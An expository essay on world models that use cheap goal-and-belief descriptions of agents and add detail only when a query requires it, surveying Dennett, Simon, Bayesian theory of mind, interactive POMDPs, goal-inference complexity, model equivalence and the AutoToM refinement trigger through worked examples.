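# World models that add detail about agents only when a question requires it

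## Cheap and detailed descriptions of the same person

A world model is a system's internal account of how the world works, which the system uses to answer questions. A weather service's simulation of the atmosphere is a narrow world model. A system that could forecast elections, harvests and chess games would need a much broader one. A question put to a world model is called a query, and the answer is a probability or a probability distribution, such as a 70% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow or a spread of likely wheat prices for next March.

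Many queries depend on what people do. For example, next March's wheat price depends on what farmers plant and what governments tax. A broad world model therefore has to include descriptions of agents, which are things that act on goals and beliefs, such as people, animals, firms and some computer programs. It can describe an agent by its goals and beliefs, or use more computation to reproduce how the agent thinks. One possible design uses the simpler description by default and switches to the detailed one only when a query requires it.

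Suppose a chess player has White in a club game, and her knight can move to a square where it attacks Black's king and queen at once (a fork). Black has to save the king, and she then takes the queen. The query is how likely she is to play the knight move.

An intentional description is a model that predicts an agent's actions from her goals and beliefs, assuming that she acts roughly sensibly. Here the whole description is that the player wants to win and sees the fork, which makes the knight move very likely. It leaves out how she found the move, how long she looked, and what else she considered.

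A cognitive simulation is a model that reproduces the steps of her thinking, including its limits and mistakes. For example, she might look at checks and captures first, then at moves that rescue any piece under attack. She follows each candidate two or three moves deep and drops a line as soon as it seems to lose material. With less than a minute on her clock, she plays the first candidate that looks safe. In this position the knight move gives check, so it is among the first moves she considers, and she finds it. The simulation took far more work than the one-line description and produced the same forecast.

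If the fork instead works only after a quiet preparatory move, neither a check nor a capture, and she has forty seconds left, the simulation never reaches the quiet move and predicts a safe recapture. The intentional description can match that prediction if someone changes "sees the fork" to "does not see the fork", but its list of goals and beliefs doesn't show when to make that change. The simulation works out what she sees, whereas the intentional description has to be given it.

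Many models fall between these two. An agent model's level of detail, or resolution, is how much of the agent's mind it represents. Models can differ in which mental states they include (only her wish to win, or also her fear of losing on time), how many past moments they cover (this position, or her last ten games against the same opponent), and how many steps of reasoning they follow. Researchers have built formal agent models at many levels of detail, and a modeler can add detail in one respect without changing the others.

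### Physical, design and intentional stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of these different ways of predicting the same thing. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considered how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move.

From the physical stance, one predicts the chess computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to calculate, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, one assumes that each part does its job and follows the program's instructions through to the move. This stance allows several levels of detail, since the smallest parts in the account can be strategy generators, multipliers or single transistors. From the intentional stance,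 one asks what move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information in the machine. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so that only the intentional stance still worked.

He regarded the choice among stances as practical. The same person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

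On Dennett's account, intentional prediction can fail because the predictor mistakes the machine's goals or information, because the position has no single best move, or because the predictor is too weak a player to find the best move. The last case is easy to overlook because the intentional description is short, but someone still has to work out what a sensible agent would do, and for a grandmaster's next move that can be harder than anything else in the problem.

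When a stance fails, we drop to a lower one. Dennett (1981) illustrates this in *True Believers* with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring by glancing at the dial. A more exact prediction requires looking at the gears, and predicting what the clock does when somebody pumps it full of liquid helium requires physics.

We give up the intentional stance more slowly with people, and in a particular order. In the 1971 paper, Dennett observed that when someone acts against our predictions, we first revise what we think she knew (she must not have heard) or how much she cares about each of her goals. We doubt her rationality only after that. In extreme cases we stop explaining her behavior by reasons and predict from observed patterns of response. His example is an asylum attendant handling a patient who compulsively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. With the chess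 player, we would first suppose that she thought the knight could not safely move, then that she is content with a draw, and then that she stops looking at quiet moves when she has under a minute left. The first two explanations stay within the intentional stance, and only the last concerns how her thinking works.

Dennett also saw that the shift from the intentional stance to the design stance can be gradual. If a creature follows a basic rule of logic on some subjects but not others, one can replace the general rule with a separate rule for each subject where the creature reasons correctly. The intentional description becomes more cumbersome as one adds more such flaws, until one is predicting from the design stance. A system that adjusts its level of detail could therefore make partial corrections well short of a full simulation.

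A cognitive simulation belongs roughly to the design stance. The fit is loose because design-stance prediction assumes that the parts work as designed, while a simulation of a tired chess player has to include the ways in which they do not. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon drew a closely related distinction between substantive and procedural rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the actor's goals within given conditions, so it depends on only one thing about the actor, her goals. Procedural rationality, which Simon described as the concern of psychologists, is about how she reaches her decision. An intentional description needs beliefs as well as goals, but like substantive rationality it leaves out the procedure.

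### What the cheap description gives up

The intentional stance rarely picks out a single action. Dennett wrote in 1981 that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical chess position have any merit, and the stance narrows the prediction to those. Someone using it cannot predict a stock trader's exact orders, but may be very confident that she will not buy utilities today.

How much accuracy a model loses by leaving out detail depends on the query. Dennett imagined a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian who predicts human behaviour by physics alone. Both observe a Mrs. Gardner on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull up within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only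 by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking at one junction that avoids a collision. Nearly all of that detail is unnecessary for this query, but only that detail would help predict the exact second of arrival.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this trade between length and accuracy easier to measure. He printed frames of 900 black and white dots that showed five black squares in a row, then scrambled some of the dots at random. One can transmit a frame exactly by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by sending the rule for the squares and a list of exceptions, which is shorter if the exceptions are few. Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list. Millhouse (2021) has since argued for a stricter test, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system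 faithfully as an instance of the pattern. The trade between length and accuracy does not depend on which test is right.

Two of Dennett's characters, Jones and Brown, bet on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his much more complicated rule misses only about 5% of the time. Brown claims his pattern is better. Jones replies that Brown has to work hard for each prediction, while Jones places more bets in the same time and gets just as rich, perhaps richer. Dennett wrote that the choice between the rules depends on how quickly and reliably one can detect the simple pattern, how dangerous errors are and how much calculation one can do.

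People face this trade-off whenever they predict each other. It is easy to predict that a man will duck when somebody throws a brick at him, and hopeless to derive this by tracing photons to his eye and chemical signals along his nerves. Dennett accepted that physical predictions beat design-stance predictions, which beat intentional ones, when they can be carried out. But physical predictions are less portable and usually take an impractical amount of computation. Jones and Brown each stick to one rule. A system that adjusts its level of detail would bet like Jones on most items and like Brown on the few where Jones's errors matter most.

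### Measuring the errors and the cost

Comparing Jones with Brown requires a common measure of error. The usual one for probabilistic forecasts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose the intentional description gives the knight move a probability of 0.8. If she plays it, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If she plays something else, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

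Log loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and in bits when it is to base 2. A forecaster loses one nat when an event happens that she gave a probability of about 0.37. One bit is 0.693 nats, so Dennett's 900-bit list of dots comes to about 624 nats. Loss and description length share a unit because an ideal code gives each item a length equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, so better forecasts of the dots also give a shorter description of them.

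Entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster whose probabilities match the true frequencies. No forecaster with the same information can do better on average. If the player chooses the knight move 80% of the time in positions like this, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 0.50 nats. In a position with thirty legal moves, someone who knows only the rules and spreads her forecast evenly loses ln 30 = 3.40 nats. If she also takes the intentional stance, she adds one line saying that the player wants to win. If that line narrows the field to six equally likely moves, her loss falls by 1.61 nats, to ln 6 = 1.79.

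Finer detail can reduce the loss by sharpening forecasts or by correcting wrong ones. Dennett's example of Jones and Brown illustrates sharpening. Jones bets on the black squares in a frame with 33% noise, so he is wrong about a third of the time. Brown uses extra structure to make sharper forecasts. If both men state their error rates honestly, Jones loses 0.63 nats per bet on average and Brown loses 0.20, a difference of a little over 0.4. As an example of correction, suppose the player finds the fork only half the time when she is short of time, but the intentional description still puts the probability at 0.8. The average loss is then 0.92 nats. A simulation that gives the correct probability of 0.5 loses 0.69, which saves about 0.22, though it may still be unable to predict which of her hurried games will go well.

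Whether 0.22 nats is worth a simulation depends on how much computation the simulation takes. The general idea goes back to Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which aimed to replace the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with one whose information and computing capacity match those of actual organisms. This chooser starts with a very coarse picture of which actions lead to which outcomes, looks for outcomes that would be good enough, and gathers information to refine only the part of the picture that involves them. Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. This is his own rough estimate, from two positions, of how well his method works, but the reduction is so large that the exact figure hardly matters.

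Falk Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned the idea into a general method for modelling the mind. Resource-rational analysis assumes that a mind makes the best use of limited computation, and it looks for the mental procedure *h* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)]$$

among the procedures that a given brain can run. Here *u* is the value of the resulting judgment or decision, *t_h* is the time the procedure takes, *ρ* is the amount of mental resources it ties up, and *λ* is what those resources would be worth elsewhere, per unit of time. For a world model, one can take the value of a forecast to be minus its log loss and the cost to be computing time. The detailed simulation is then worth running only when it is likely to save more nats than the same computing time would save on other queries. Lieder and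 Griffiths do not suppose that people solve this problem afresh for each decision, which would itself take a great deal of thought. They think that evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it already, and that what people use in the moment is often a simple rule. As for how close people come to the optimum, they wrote that it was too early to know.

A world model that uses simple, low-compute descriptions of agents by default raises three questions. The first is what triggers refinement, meaning the replacement or correction of a coarse agent model while the system answers a query, and how the system builds the finer model. The second is whether a learner with limited computing power would learn to switch between levels of detail in training or would settle on one level for everything. The third is how to assess claims that a model contains no detailed agents, which matter for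 proposals such as Scientist AI, a design for a predictive system without goals of its own. If a system uses a one-line description of a person on almost every query and simulates the person's mind step by step only on the rare query that needs it, an inspector who looks only at ordinary queries will find no detailed agent. It is unclear how much this would establish.

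## Levels of detail in models of agents, and what each costs

Researchers have formalized several kinds of model that fall between a one-line description of an agent and a step-by-step simulation of the agent's thinking. An example shows how the simplest of them differ. A woman is walking home along a street with a grocery on the far side. The grocery closed for good this morning, but nobody has told her, and she can't read the notice on the door from across the road. The query is whether she will cross to the shop.

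### Counting what she does

The simplest agent models leave out the mind altogether. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, call such models subintentional. Their plainest example gives every action the same probability. A slightly better one, which game theorists call fictitious play, assumes that the agent draws her actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, and estimates it from how often she has taken each action:

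$$P(a) = \frac{n_a + \alpha_a}{\sum_{a'} (n_{a'} + \alpha_{a'})}$$

Here *n_a* is the number of times she has taken action *a*, and *α_a* is a small starting count that keeps an action nobody has seen from having zero probability. Suppose she has walked down this street 20 times and crossed to the grocery on 6 of them. With starting counts of 1, the probability that she crosses today is 7/22, or 0.32.

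This model needs only one counter for each action and one addition for each observation. But its forecast is 0.32 whether or not she has milk at home, and it would still be 0.32 if the grocery had closed.

### A goal, pursued with some noise

Now suppose the observer knows that she has run out of milk. The usual way to turn a goal into a forecast is noisy rational choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice:

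$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a,g))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a',g))}$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then pursuing goal *g* as well as possible. The number *β* sets how reliably she picks the best action. At *β* = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as *β* grows the probability of the best action approaches 1.

The value of each option is minus the minutes of extra walking. Buying milk at the grocery adds 2 minutes to her walk, and buying it at the next shop adds 8. With *β* = 0.5, the probability that she crosses to an open grocery is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.95. On a day when she needs milk, this prediction is much more confident than one based on how often she has crossed in the past.

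But the grocery is closed, so crossing really takes 10 minutes, 2 wasted and then 8 to the other shop. The formula now gives crossing a probability of 0.27. If she does cross, the log loss is 1.31 nats, compared with 1.15 nats from simply counting. Adjusting *β* doesn't fix this, because crossing is in fact the worse action and the formula never gives it more than one half. An observer who thinks her more rational and sets *β* = 2 gets a log loss of 4.0 nats. The formula covers unsystematic departures from the best action, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges while using it to infer goals from descriptions in words, but someone who hasn't heard that the grocery is closed departs systematically.

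*Q* is the part that takes computation. In the shop example it takes two sums, but in general the observer needs to know how well things could go after every action, which means solving the agent's planning problem for her. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that early versions did this for the whole state space in advance. *NIPE* does less work by running A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route to a goal, only for the states and actions that come up. It still has to find the best plan from each of them.

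### What she believes

The obvious repair is to compute her choice from what she believes instead of from what is true. The standard formal tool is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent never sees the state of the world directly. She receives observations, keeps a probability distribution *b* over states, and revises it after each action *a* and observation *o*:

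$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

*T* gives the chance that the world moves from *s* to *s′*, and *O* the chance of observing *o* there. In the shop example, her value for crossing is the average over what she thinks possible, weighted by probability. If she is 95% sure the grocery is open, crossing has a value of 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−10) = −2.4, compared with −8 for walking on, and she crosses with probability 0.94.

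The observer may not know whether she has heard about the closure. If he thinks it 80% likely that she hasn't, his forecast that she will cross is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.81. If she crosses, he loses 0.21 nats, less than a fifth of the loss from either simpler model.

The observer can also run the model backwards, inferring the woman's beliefs from her actions. When he sees her cross, his probability that she hasn't heard rises from 0.80 to 0.93. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people understand each other in roughly this way. They expect others to plan approximately rationally given their beliefs, and they use Bayes' rule to infer the mental states behind others' actions. This approach is now called Bayesian theory of mind, after "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states.

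Her walking on would tell him less. Suppose he starts out 70% sure that she needs milk, and gives her the same 0.27 chance of crossing for no reason if she doesn't. If she walks on, the probability that she has milk rises from 0.30 to 0.62, and the probability that she has heard rises from 0.20 to 0.41. He would need more evidence to tell which of the two explanations is right.

The model also needs a source for the 95% and the 80%. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, object that Bayesian theory of mind generally takes beliefs as inputs. They want to derive beliefs from a person's history of access to information: what she came across, in what order, from whom, and how far she trusts the source. In their example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who sees only the label, believes the bag holds chocolate, but if a trusted friend has already told her to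 ignore the label, she believes it holds popcorn. For the woman in the street, the observer would want to know whether she passed the door this morning and whether any of her neighbours work at the shop. Their proposal is a formal specification, which they offer for empirical testing.

Representing beliefs takes a lot of memory, because a belief assigns a probability to every possible state, and just ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 states. Planning with beliefs over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Over an unlimited number of steps, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

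### How far ahead she looks

All the models so far except simple counting assume that the agent, apart from some noise, works out the best course of action. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, drop this assumption and put a limited search in its place. Their agent plans in bouts. At the start of each bout it draws a budget *η*, the number of positions it will examine, from a negative binomial distribution, which makes very short and very long bouts unlikely. With the parameters they used, the average works out at 38 positions. The agent then searches outward from where it stands, choosing which position to examine next with probability

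$$P_{\text{expand}}(s) \propto \exp(-f(s,g)/\gamma), \qquad f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$$

where *c* is the cost of getting to *s*, *h* is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal, and *γ* sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the partial plan to the last position it examined. It plans again only when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

An agent with a limited planning budget can make mistakes that noise in single actions explains badly. In a maze of doors, keys and gems where each key opens only one door, an agent that looks only a little way ahead may use its key on the first door towards a gem and get stuck at the second. Under noisy rational choice, opening the first door is evidence against wanting the gem, since a good planner would have fetched the other keys first, but under a limited planning budget it is evidence for wanting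 the gem. A limited search can also explain why the chess player with forty seconds left misses the quiet preparatory move, because her rough guess ranks it low and her search budget runs out before she reaches it.

A more detailed model of an agent often takes much less computing time than a simpler one. If the modeled agent skips most of the planning, the observer can skip it too, which saves time in worlds too large to solve outright. In a maze with about 100,000 states, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' limited-search method needed 3.3 seconds to start, while the noisy-rational baseline needed 3,326 seconds because it tried to value every state first. A version of the baseline that saw the agent's whole path in advance still needed 150 seconds. The limited-search method took longer for each new observation, 0.70 seconds against 0.12, and in a taxi game with only 125 states the baseline was quicker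 overall.

The limited-search model also came closer to human judgement. In a pilot study, eight people guessed the agent's goal at intervals along ten paths. The correlation with their average guesses was 0.89 for the limited-search model and 0.51 for the baseline. The sample was very small, and the study tested agreement with people's guesses about an agent, not predictions of what people do.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) combines limited search with noisy choice. It uses the exponential formula for choosing actions but takes the values from a limited search that improves them as the agent goes along. It also doesn't list every goal in advance. In a game where an agent spells words with lettered blocks, the program proposes "pink" as a goal when it sees an *i* on top of an *n*.

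### What she thinks other people think

Suppose a friend has arranged to meet the woman outside the grocery and has read the closure notice. Whether he waits there depends on whether he thinks she knows about the closure, so predicting what he will do requires a model of him that contains a model of her.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP handles this by widening what counts as a state. For an agent *i* dealing with an agent *j*, the states at nesting level *l* are

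$$IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1}$$

where *S* is the set of physical states and *M* is the set of candidate models of *j*, which go up to one level lower. At level 0 an agent has beliefs about the physical world only and treats everyone else as noise in it. At level 1 she also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other person, and so on upward.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which one door hides a prize worth 10 points and another hides a tiger that loses the player 100. A player can open a door, or give up 1 point to listen for growls, which she hears from the tiger's side 85% of the time. In the two-player version, the tiger is placed behind a random door whenever either player opens one. A level-0 player can allow for this only by assuming that doors open at random now and then, so she trusts earlier growls less at every turn. A level-1 player can work out when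 the other player is likely to have heard enough to open a door, and listen for the creak of the door. They show that plans of this kind are at least as good as those that treat the other player as noise, and usually better.

Solving an interactive POMDP nested to level *l*, with at most *M* candidate models at each level, means solving on the order of *M^l* ordinary POMDPs, each with the difficulties described above. With ten candidates per level, that is 10 problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. The number of candidate models also grows over time, because they have to cover everything the other player may have observed. The two-player tiger game has six possible observations per turn, so one starting model can branch into 36 after two turns and about 60 million after ten.

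Much of this computation is due to hidden information. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a nested model for settings where everyone can see the whole state, and its planning time grows only linearly with the depth of reasoning and the number of steps planned. Gurney and Marsella define the gain from one more level as the expected rise in confidence from reasoning to depth *k* instead of *k* − 1. Going deeper stops being worthwhile when this gain no longer justifies the extra computation. However, an agent that stops at level 2 may fail to predict an opponent who reasons at level 3.

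### Simulating how she thinks

Apart from the search budget, these models describe only what an agent wants, believes and can do, regardless of the brain or machine she runs on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi noted that behaviour may also depend on processor speed and available memory. They suggested adding such facts to the description, calling the result a complete type. It would predict more accurately but be more complex, and they left its definition to later work. A cognitive simulation goes furthest in this direction. For the woman in the street, it might include how she notices the shop while looking at her phone, whether she thinks of the milk at that moment, and how she chooses between two routes that seem equally good.

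No general formula gives the computation needed to simulate an agent's reasoning, but a rough estimate is possible. Each run takes at least as much computation as the steps of thought it reproduces. A run yields only one action, so estimating a probability near one half to within about 0.05 takes 100 runs, and to within 0.01 takes 2,500. The observer must repeat these runs for each hypothesis about the agent's memory and habits that he can't rule out.

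### More than one scale

A modeller can add kinds of detail one at a time, as with the chess player, even though these models look like a ladder. Alanqary and colleagues built an agent that can confuse its goal (spelling "paer" for "pear"), not plan far enough ahead, or make a slip when carrying out an action, and they could switch off each kind of mistake independently. The nesting level of an interactive POMDP is independent of how many moves ahead its agents plan. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds mental variables and past moments as separate steps.

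In the shop example, an observer can add a belief about the closure without looking at any earlier walk. He can look further back, to whether she crossed yesterday and found the shelves half empty, without considering what she thinks her friend thinks. Each addition makes the problem grow in its own way:

| What the observer adds | How the number of cases grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *m* yes-or-no mental variables | 2^*m* | 10 variables: 1,024 |
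| *t* past moments | (2^*m*)^*t* | 3 variables over 5 moments: 32,768 |
| *l* levels of nesting | *M*^*l* | 10 candidate models, 3 levels: 1,000 |
| *d* steps of search | *b*^*d* | 30 options at each step, 3 steps: 27,000 |

These counts assume the observer lists every case. If each mental state depends only on the one before, the observer can instead go through the moments in order and keep only the best explanation ending in each state. Five moments with three variables then take at most 64 comparisons per moment, or about 320 in all, instead of a list of 32,768 cases.

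### When inferring goals is tractable

That shortcut works only for some kinds of mind, and complexity theory can identify them. An observer usually has to infer an agent's goal from past actions before using it to forecast the next one. In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2010) asked when an observer can find the most probable goals behind a sequence of actions in a reasonable time. They analysed three models from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's work: an agent with one fixed goal, one whose goal can change from moment to moment, and one that pursues an overall goal through a series of subgoals. Inferring the goals is tractable in all three, meaning that the time needed grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence. This is because each action depends on only a few nearby variables, so an algorithm can work through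 the sequence in small overlapping pieces.

People often have several goals at once. The woman may want milk, want to get home before it rains, and want to avoid the grocer, and each step she takes reflects all of these. Blokpoel and colleagues proved that inferring goals is then NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a goal inference problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of yes-or-no values to variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Each variable becomes a goal, and each condition becomes an action that the agent takes exactly when her goals satisfy it. An observer who sees her take every action and finds goals that explain them all has solved the puzzle.

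Inferring an agent's goals remains hard even when each goal can take only two values, and even when the observer sees very few actions or very many. It becomes tractable when the agent has few simultaneous goals, because the combinatorial explosion depends only on the number of goals. Five yes-or-no goals have 32 combinations, and thirty have over a billion. Inference also becomes tractable when the most probable explanation is very probable, so if an agent has many goals but her behaviour points clearly to one combination, her goals are not hard to infer. This is awkward for a system that refines on demand, because the agents whose goals are hardest to infer include those whose behaviour fits several explanations about equally well, and coarse forecasts are often least certain for these agents.

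The proofs assume that the probability of each action in each state under each goal is already known, so they count the work of inferring goals but not the planning that produces those probabilities. In the maze, that planning took almost all of the baseline's time. The proofs also assume that the observer sees every state. They apply to exact answers in the worst case, so many ordinary cases may be easier.

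### When extra detail changes nothing

The observer can often avoid this extra work because several detailed models lead to the same forecast. Two models of an agent are behaviourally equivalent if they predict the same actions in every situation that matters, and the observer then gains nothing by telling them apart.

*Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) tested how far this can shrink a set of models in a simulated classroom. A bully decides whether to pick on a victim while another pupil looks on, and a teacher may punish him. The bully has to predict the teacher, whose preferences are three weights that add up to 1, one for each pupil's welfare. Varying the weights in steps of 0.5 gives 6 possible teachers, steps of 0.1 give 66, and steps of 0.01 give 5,151. The teacher also has 7 possible responses to each of 4 combinations of pupil behaviour, which makes 2,401 possible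 punishment policies.

Pynadath and Marsella went through the 66 teachers one at a time and kept a teacher only if her policy differed from those already kept. They repeated this for 66 types of bully, who care in different proportions about power, the onlooker's approval and hurting the victim. Every bully ended up with 4 or 5 teachers. Across all 4,356 pairings of teacher and bully, only 8 of the 2,401 policies appeared, partly because many policies make no sense for any teacher, such as punishing the bully only when he behaves.

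A second test asks whether mistaking one model for another would cost the observer anything. It merges model *m* with a model *m′* already on the list if

$$EU(\text{plan for } m \mid m) - EU(\text{plan for } m' \mid m) \le \theta$$

where each term is the observer's expected utility when the agent really is *m* and he has planned for *m* or for *m′*. With *θ* = 0, the bullies needed only 2 to 4 teachers each. A bully who cares only about hurting the victim, for example, can ignore whether the teacher will punish him. Allowing a 10% loss let 7 of the 66 bully types manage with a single model of the teacher. For 14 other types, a wrong model could turn the expected outcome negative, so they could not give up modelling the teacher even at a tolerated loss of 100%. How much detail an agent model needs thus depends on what the observer wants from it as well as on the agent.

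The same test applies to the woman in the street. If she is 99% sure that the grocery is open instead of 95%, the probability that she crosses rises only from 0.94 to 0.95, so her exact confidence is hardly worth modelling. But if she has heard the news, the probability falls from 0.94 to 0.27. A neighbour who will call out if she is more likely than not to cross would do so whether the probability is 0.81 or 0.94, so he doesn't need a more detailed model of her if she probably hasn't heard.

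Checking whether two models are equivalent can take as much computation as using them, because Pynadath and Marsella's procedure solves both before comparing them. They suggest comparing each model only with its neighbours, or checking a random sample of situations. *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models* (Zeng and colleagues, 2011) compares only the early part of each plan and how far apart the agent's beliefs are where the comparison stops. Complete plans grow exponentially with the number of steps, so this saves a great deal of computation, with some loss in the quality of the result.

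Two models are also equivalent only for a particular set of queries. In one model, the woman might cross the road because she needs milk, and in another because she likes talking to the grocer. Both may give the same answer about whether she crosses. Once she has read the notice on the door, though, the first model predicts that she walks on to the next shop, and the second that she goes home.

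## How a predictor decides that a question needs more detail

A world model that describes agents coarsely by default has to decide, for each query, whether the coarse answer is good enough. The rule it uses to decide is called the trigger.

### What refinement is worth

Let *p* be the coarse model's answer to a query and *q* the finer model's answer, each giving a probability to every possible outcome. Assume for the moment that *q* is right, so that the outcomes really do occur with those probabilities. Someone who answers *p* then has an average log loss of −Σ *q*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*), and someone who answers *q* has an average loss equal to the entropy of *q*. The difference is known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

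$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_a q(a)\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero for an outcome that has nonzero probability under *q*. In the chess example, the divergence between the simulation's 0.5 and the intentional description's 0.8 is 0.22 nats, which equals the reduction in expected log loss from using the simulation.

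The ideal rule is to refine when

$$w \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right] > c$$

Here *w* is the stake, or how much one nat of log loss matters on this query, and *c* is the average reduction in log loss that the finer model's running time would give if used on other queries. Suppose the finer model takes two seconds, and using that time on other queries would reduce log loss by 0.05 nats on average. Refinement is then worthwhile on an ordinary query if it is expected to reduce log loss by more than 0.05 nats. On a query with ten times the stake, the threshold is 0.005 nats.

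Valuing every nat of accuracy equally is a simplification. The neighbour calls out to the woman in the street whether the forecast is 0.81 or 0.94, so moving from the first to the second saves 0.07 nats without changing what he does. A system with information about how its answer will be used can assign no value to that improvement.

A more serious problem with the rule is that the divergence contains *q*, so the system has to run the finer model to calculate exactly what that model would save. By then it has already done the computation that the rule was meant to avoid. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald describe the general form of this problem in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), which deals with how a program should choose among its own computations. A practical trigger therefore has to estimate the saving using much less computation than the finer model needs.

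The predictor can get part of the way if it has some idea of what the finer model might answer. Suppose it spreads its probability over several candidates for *q*, and the coarse answer *p* is their average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right] = H(p) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(q)\right]$$

where *H* is entropy. The expected saving is the uncertainty in the coarse answer minus the uncertainty that would remain after refinement. It can never exceed *H*(*p*).

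For example, the observer's forecast of 0.81 for the woman in the street averages over whether she has heard about the closure, and it has an entropy of 0.49 nats. If he worked out where she had been today and established from that whether she had heard, the entropy would fall to 0.29 nats on average, so the extra work would reduce his uncertainty by about 0.20 nats.

This result supports the most obvious trigger, refining when the coarse answer is uncertain, because refining a nearly certain answer can save little. But the result holds only when *p* is the average of the possible finer answers. A coarse model that assumes everyone knows the shop is closed doesn't average over what people might believe, so the saving can be many times larger than *H*(*p*).

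### Refining when the answer is uncertain

AutoToM, a program by Zhang and colleagues, adds detail to its model of an agent when its answer is uncertain. It adds mental variables and past moments separately. It answers questions about characters in short stories and household videos, mostly about what they believe or want. Earlier programs of this kind needed a researcher to choose which mental variables to include. In AutoToM, the language model GPT-4o chooses them and carries out most of the other steps.

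The language model first identifies whose mind the question is about and lists that person's situation, actions and remarks along a timeline. It then proposes a minimal agent model that covers only the latest moment and the variables the question seems to need. For each hidden variable, it suggests a few possible values, and the program drops the implausible ones. The language model also estimates the probabilities that link the variables, and Bayes' rule turns these estimates into a distribution over the possible answers.

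The program scores the model *M* on the query by

$$U(M, \text{query}) = -H(P_M) - \alpha\,|M|$$

where *P_M* is the distribution over answers, |*M*| is the number of hidden mental variables, and *α* is 0.02. The first term is minus the log loss that one should expect if the model's own answer is right. The second is a charge for complexity. If the score reaches −0.693, the program accepts the answer.

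If the score is too low, AutoToM tries adding each variable the model lacks, which can be a goal, a belief, an observation, or a belief about what somebody else believes. It scores each enlarged model, keeps the best one if it improves on the old score, and repeats until no addition helps. If the score is still too low, it goes back one moment in time, starts there with a minimal model, and adds variables again. There are 30 possible model structures for one moment and 900 for two, so trying every combination would soon become impractical.

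In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with the roses she saw. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The initial model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. It isn't clear from these whether she saw the damage, so the probability that she believes the roses are fresh is 0.50. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for the two hidden variables is 0.04, which gives a utility of −0.733, just below the threshold. The program therefore adds her action and her goal, a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability rises to 0.97. The entropy falls to 0.135 and the penalty rises to 0.06, which gives a utility of −0.195, and the program stops.

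The threshold of −0.693 is quite permissive. An even split between two answers has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, so it scores exactly −0.693 before any penalty for complexity. With two hidden variables, AutoToM accepts an answer to a two-option question once the likelier option reaches about 64%. The same threshold is stricter for questions with more possible answers, since an even split between three scores −1.10 before any penalty.

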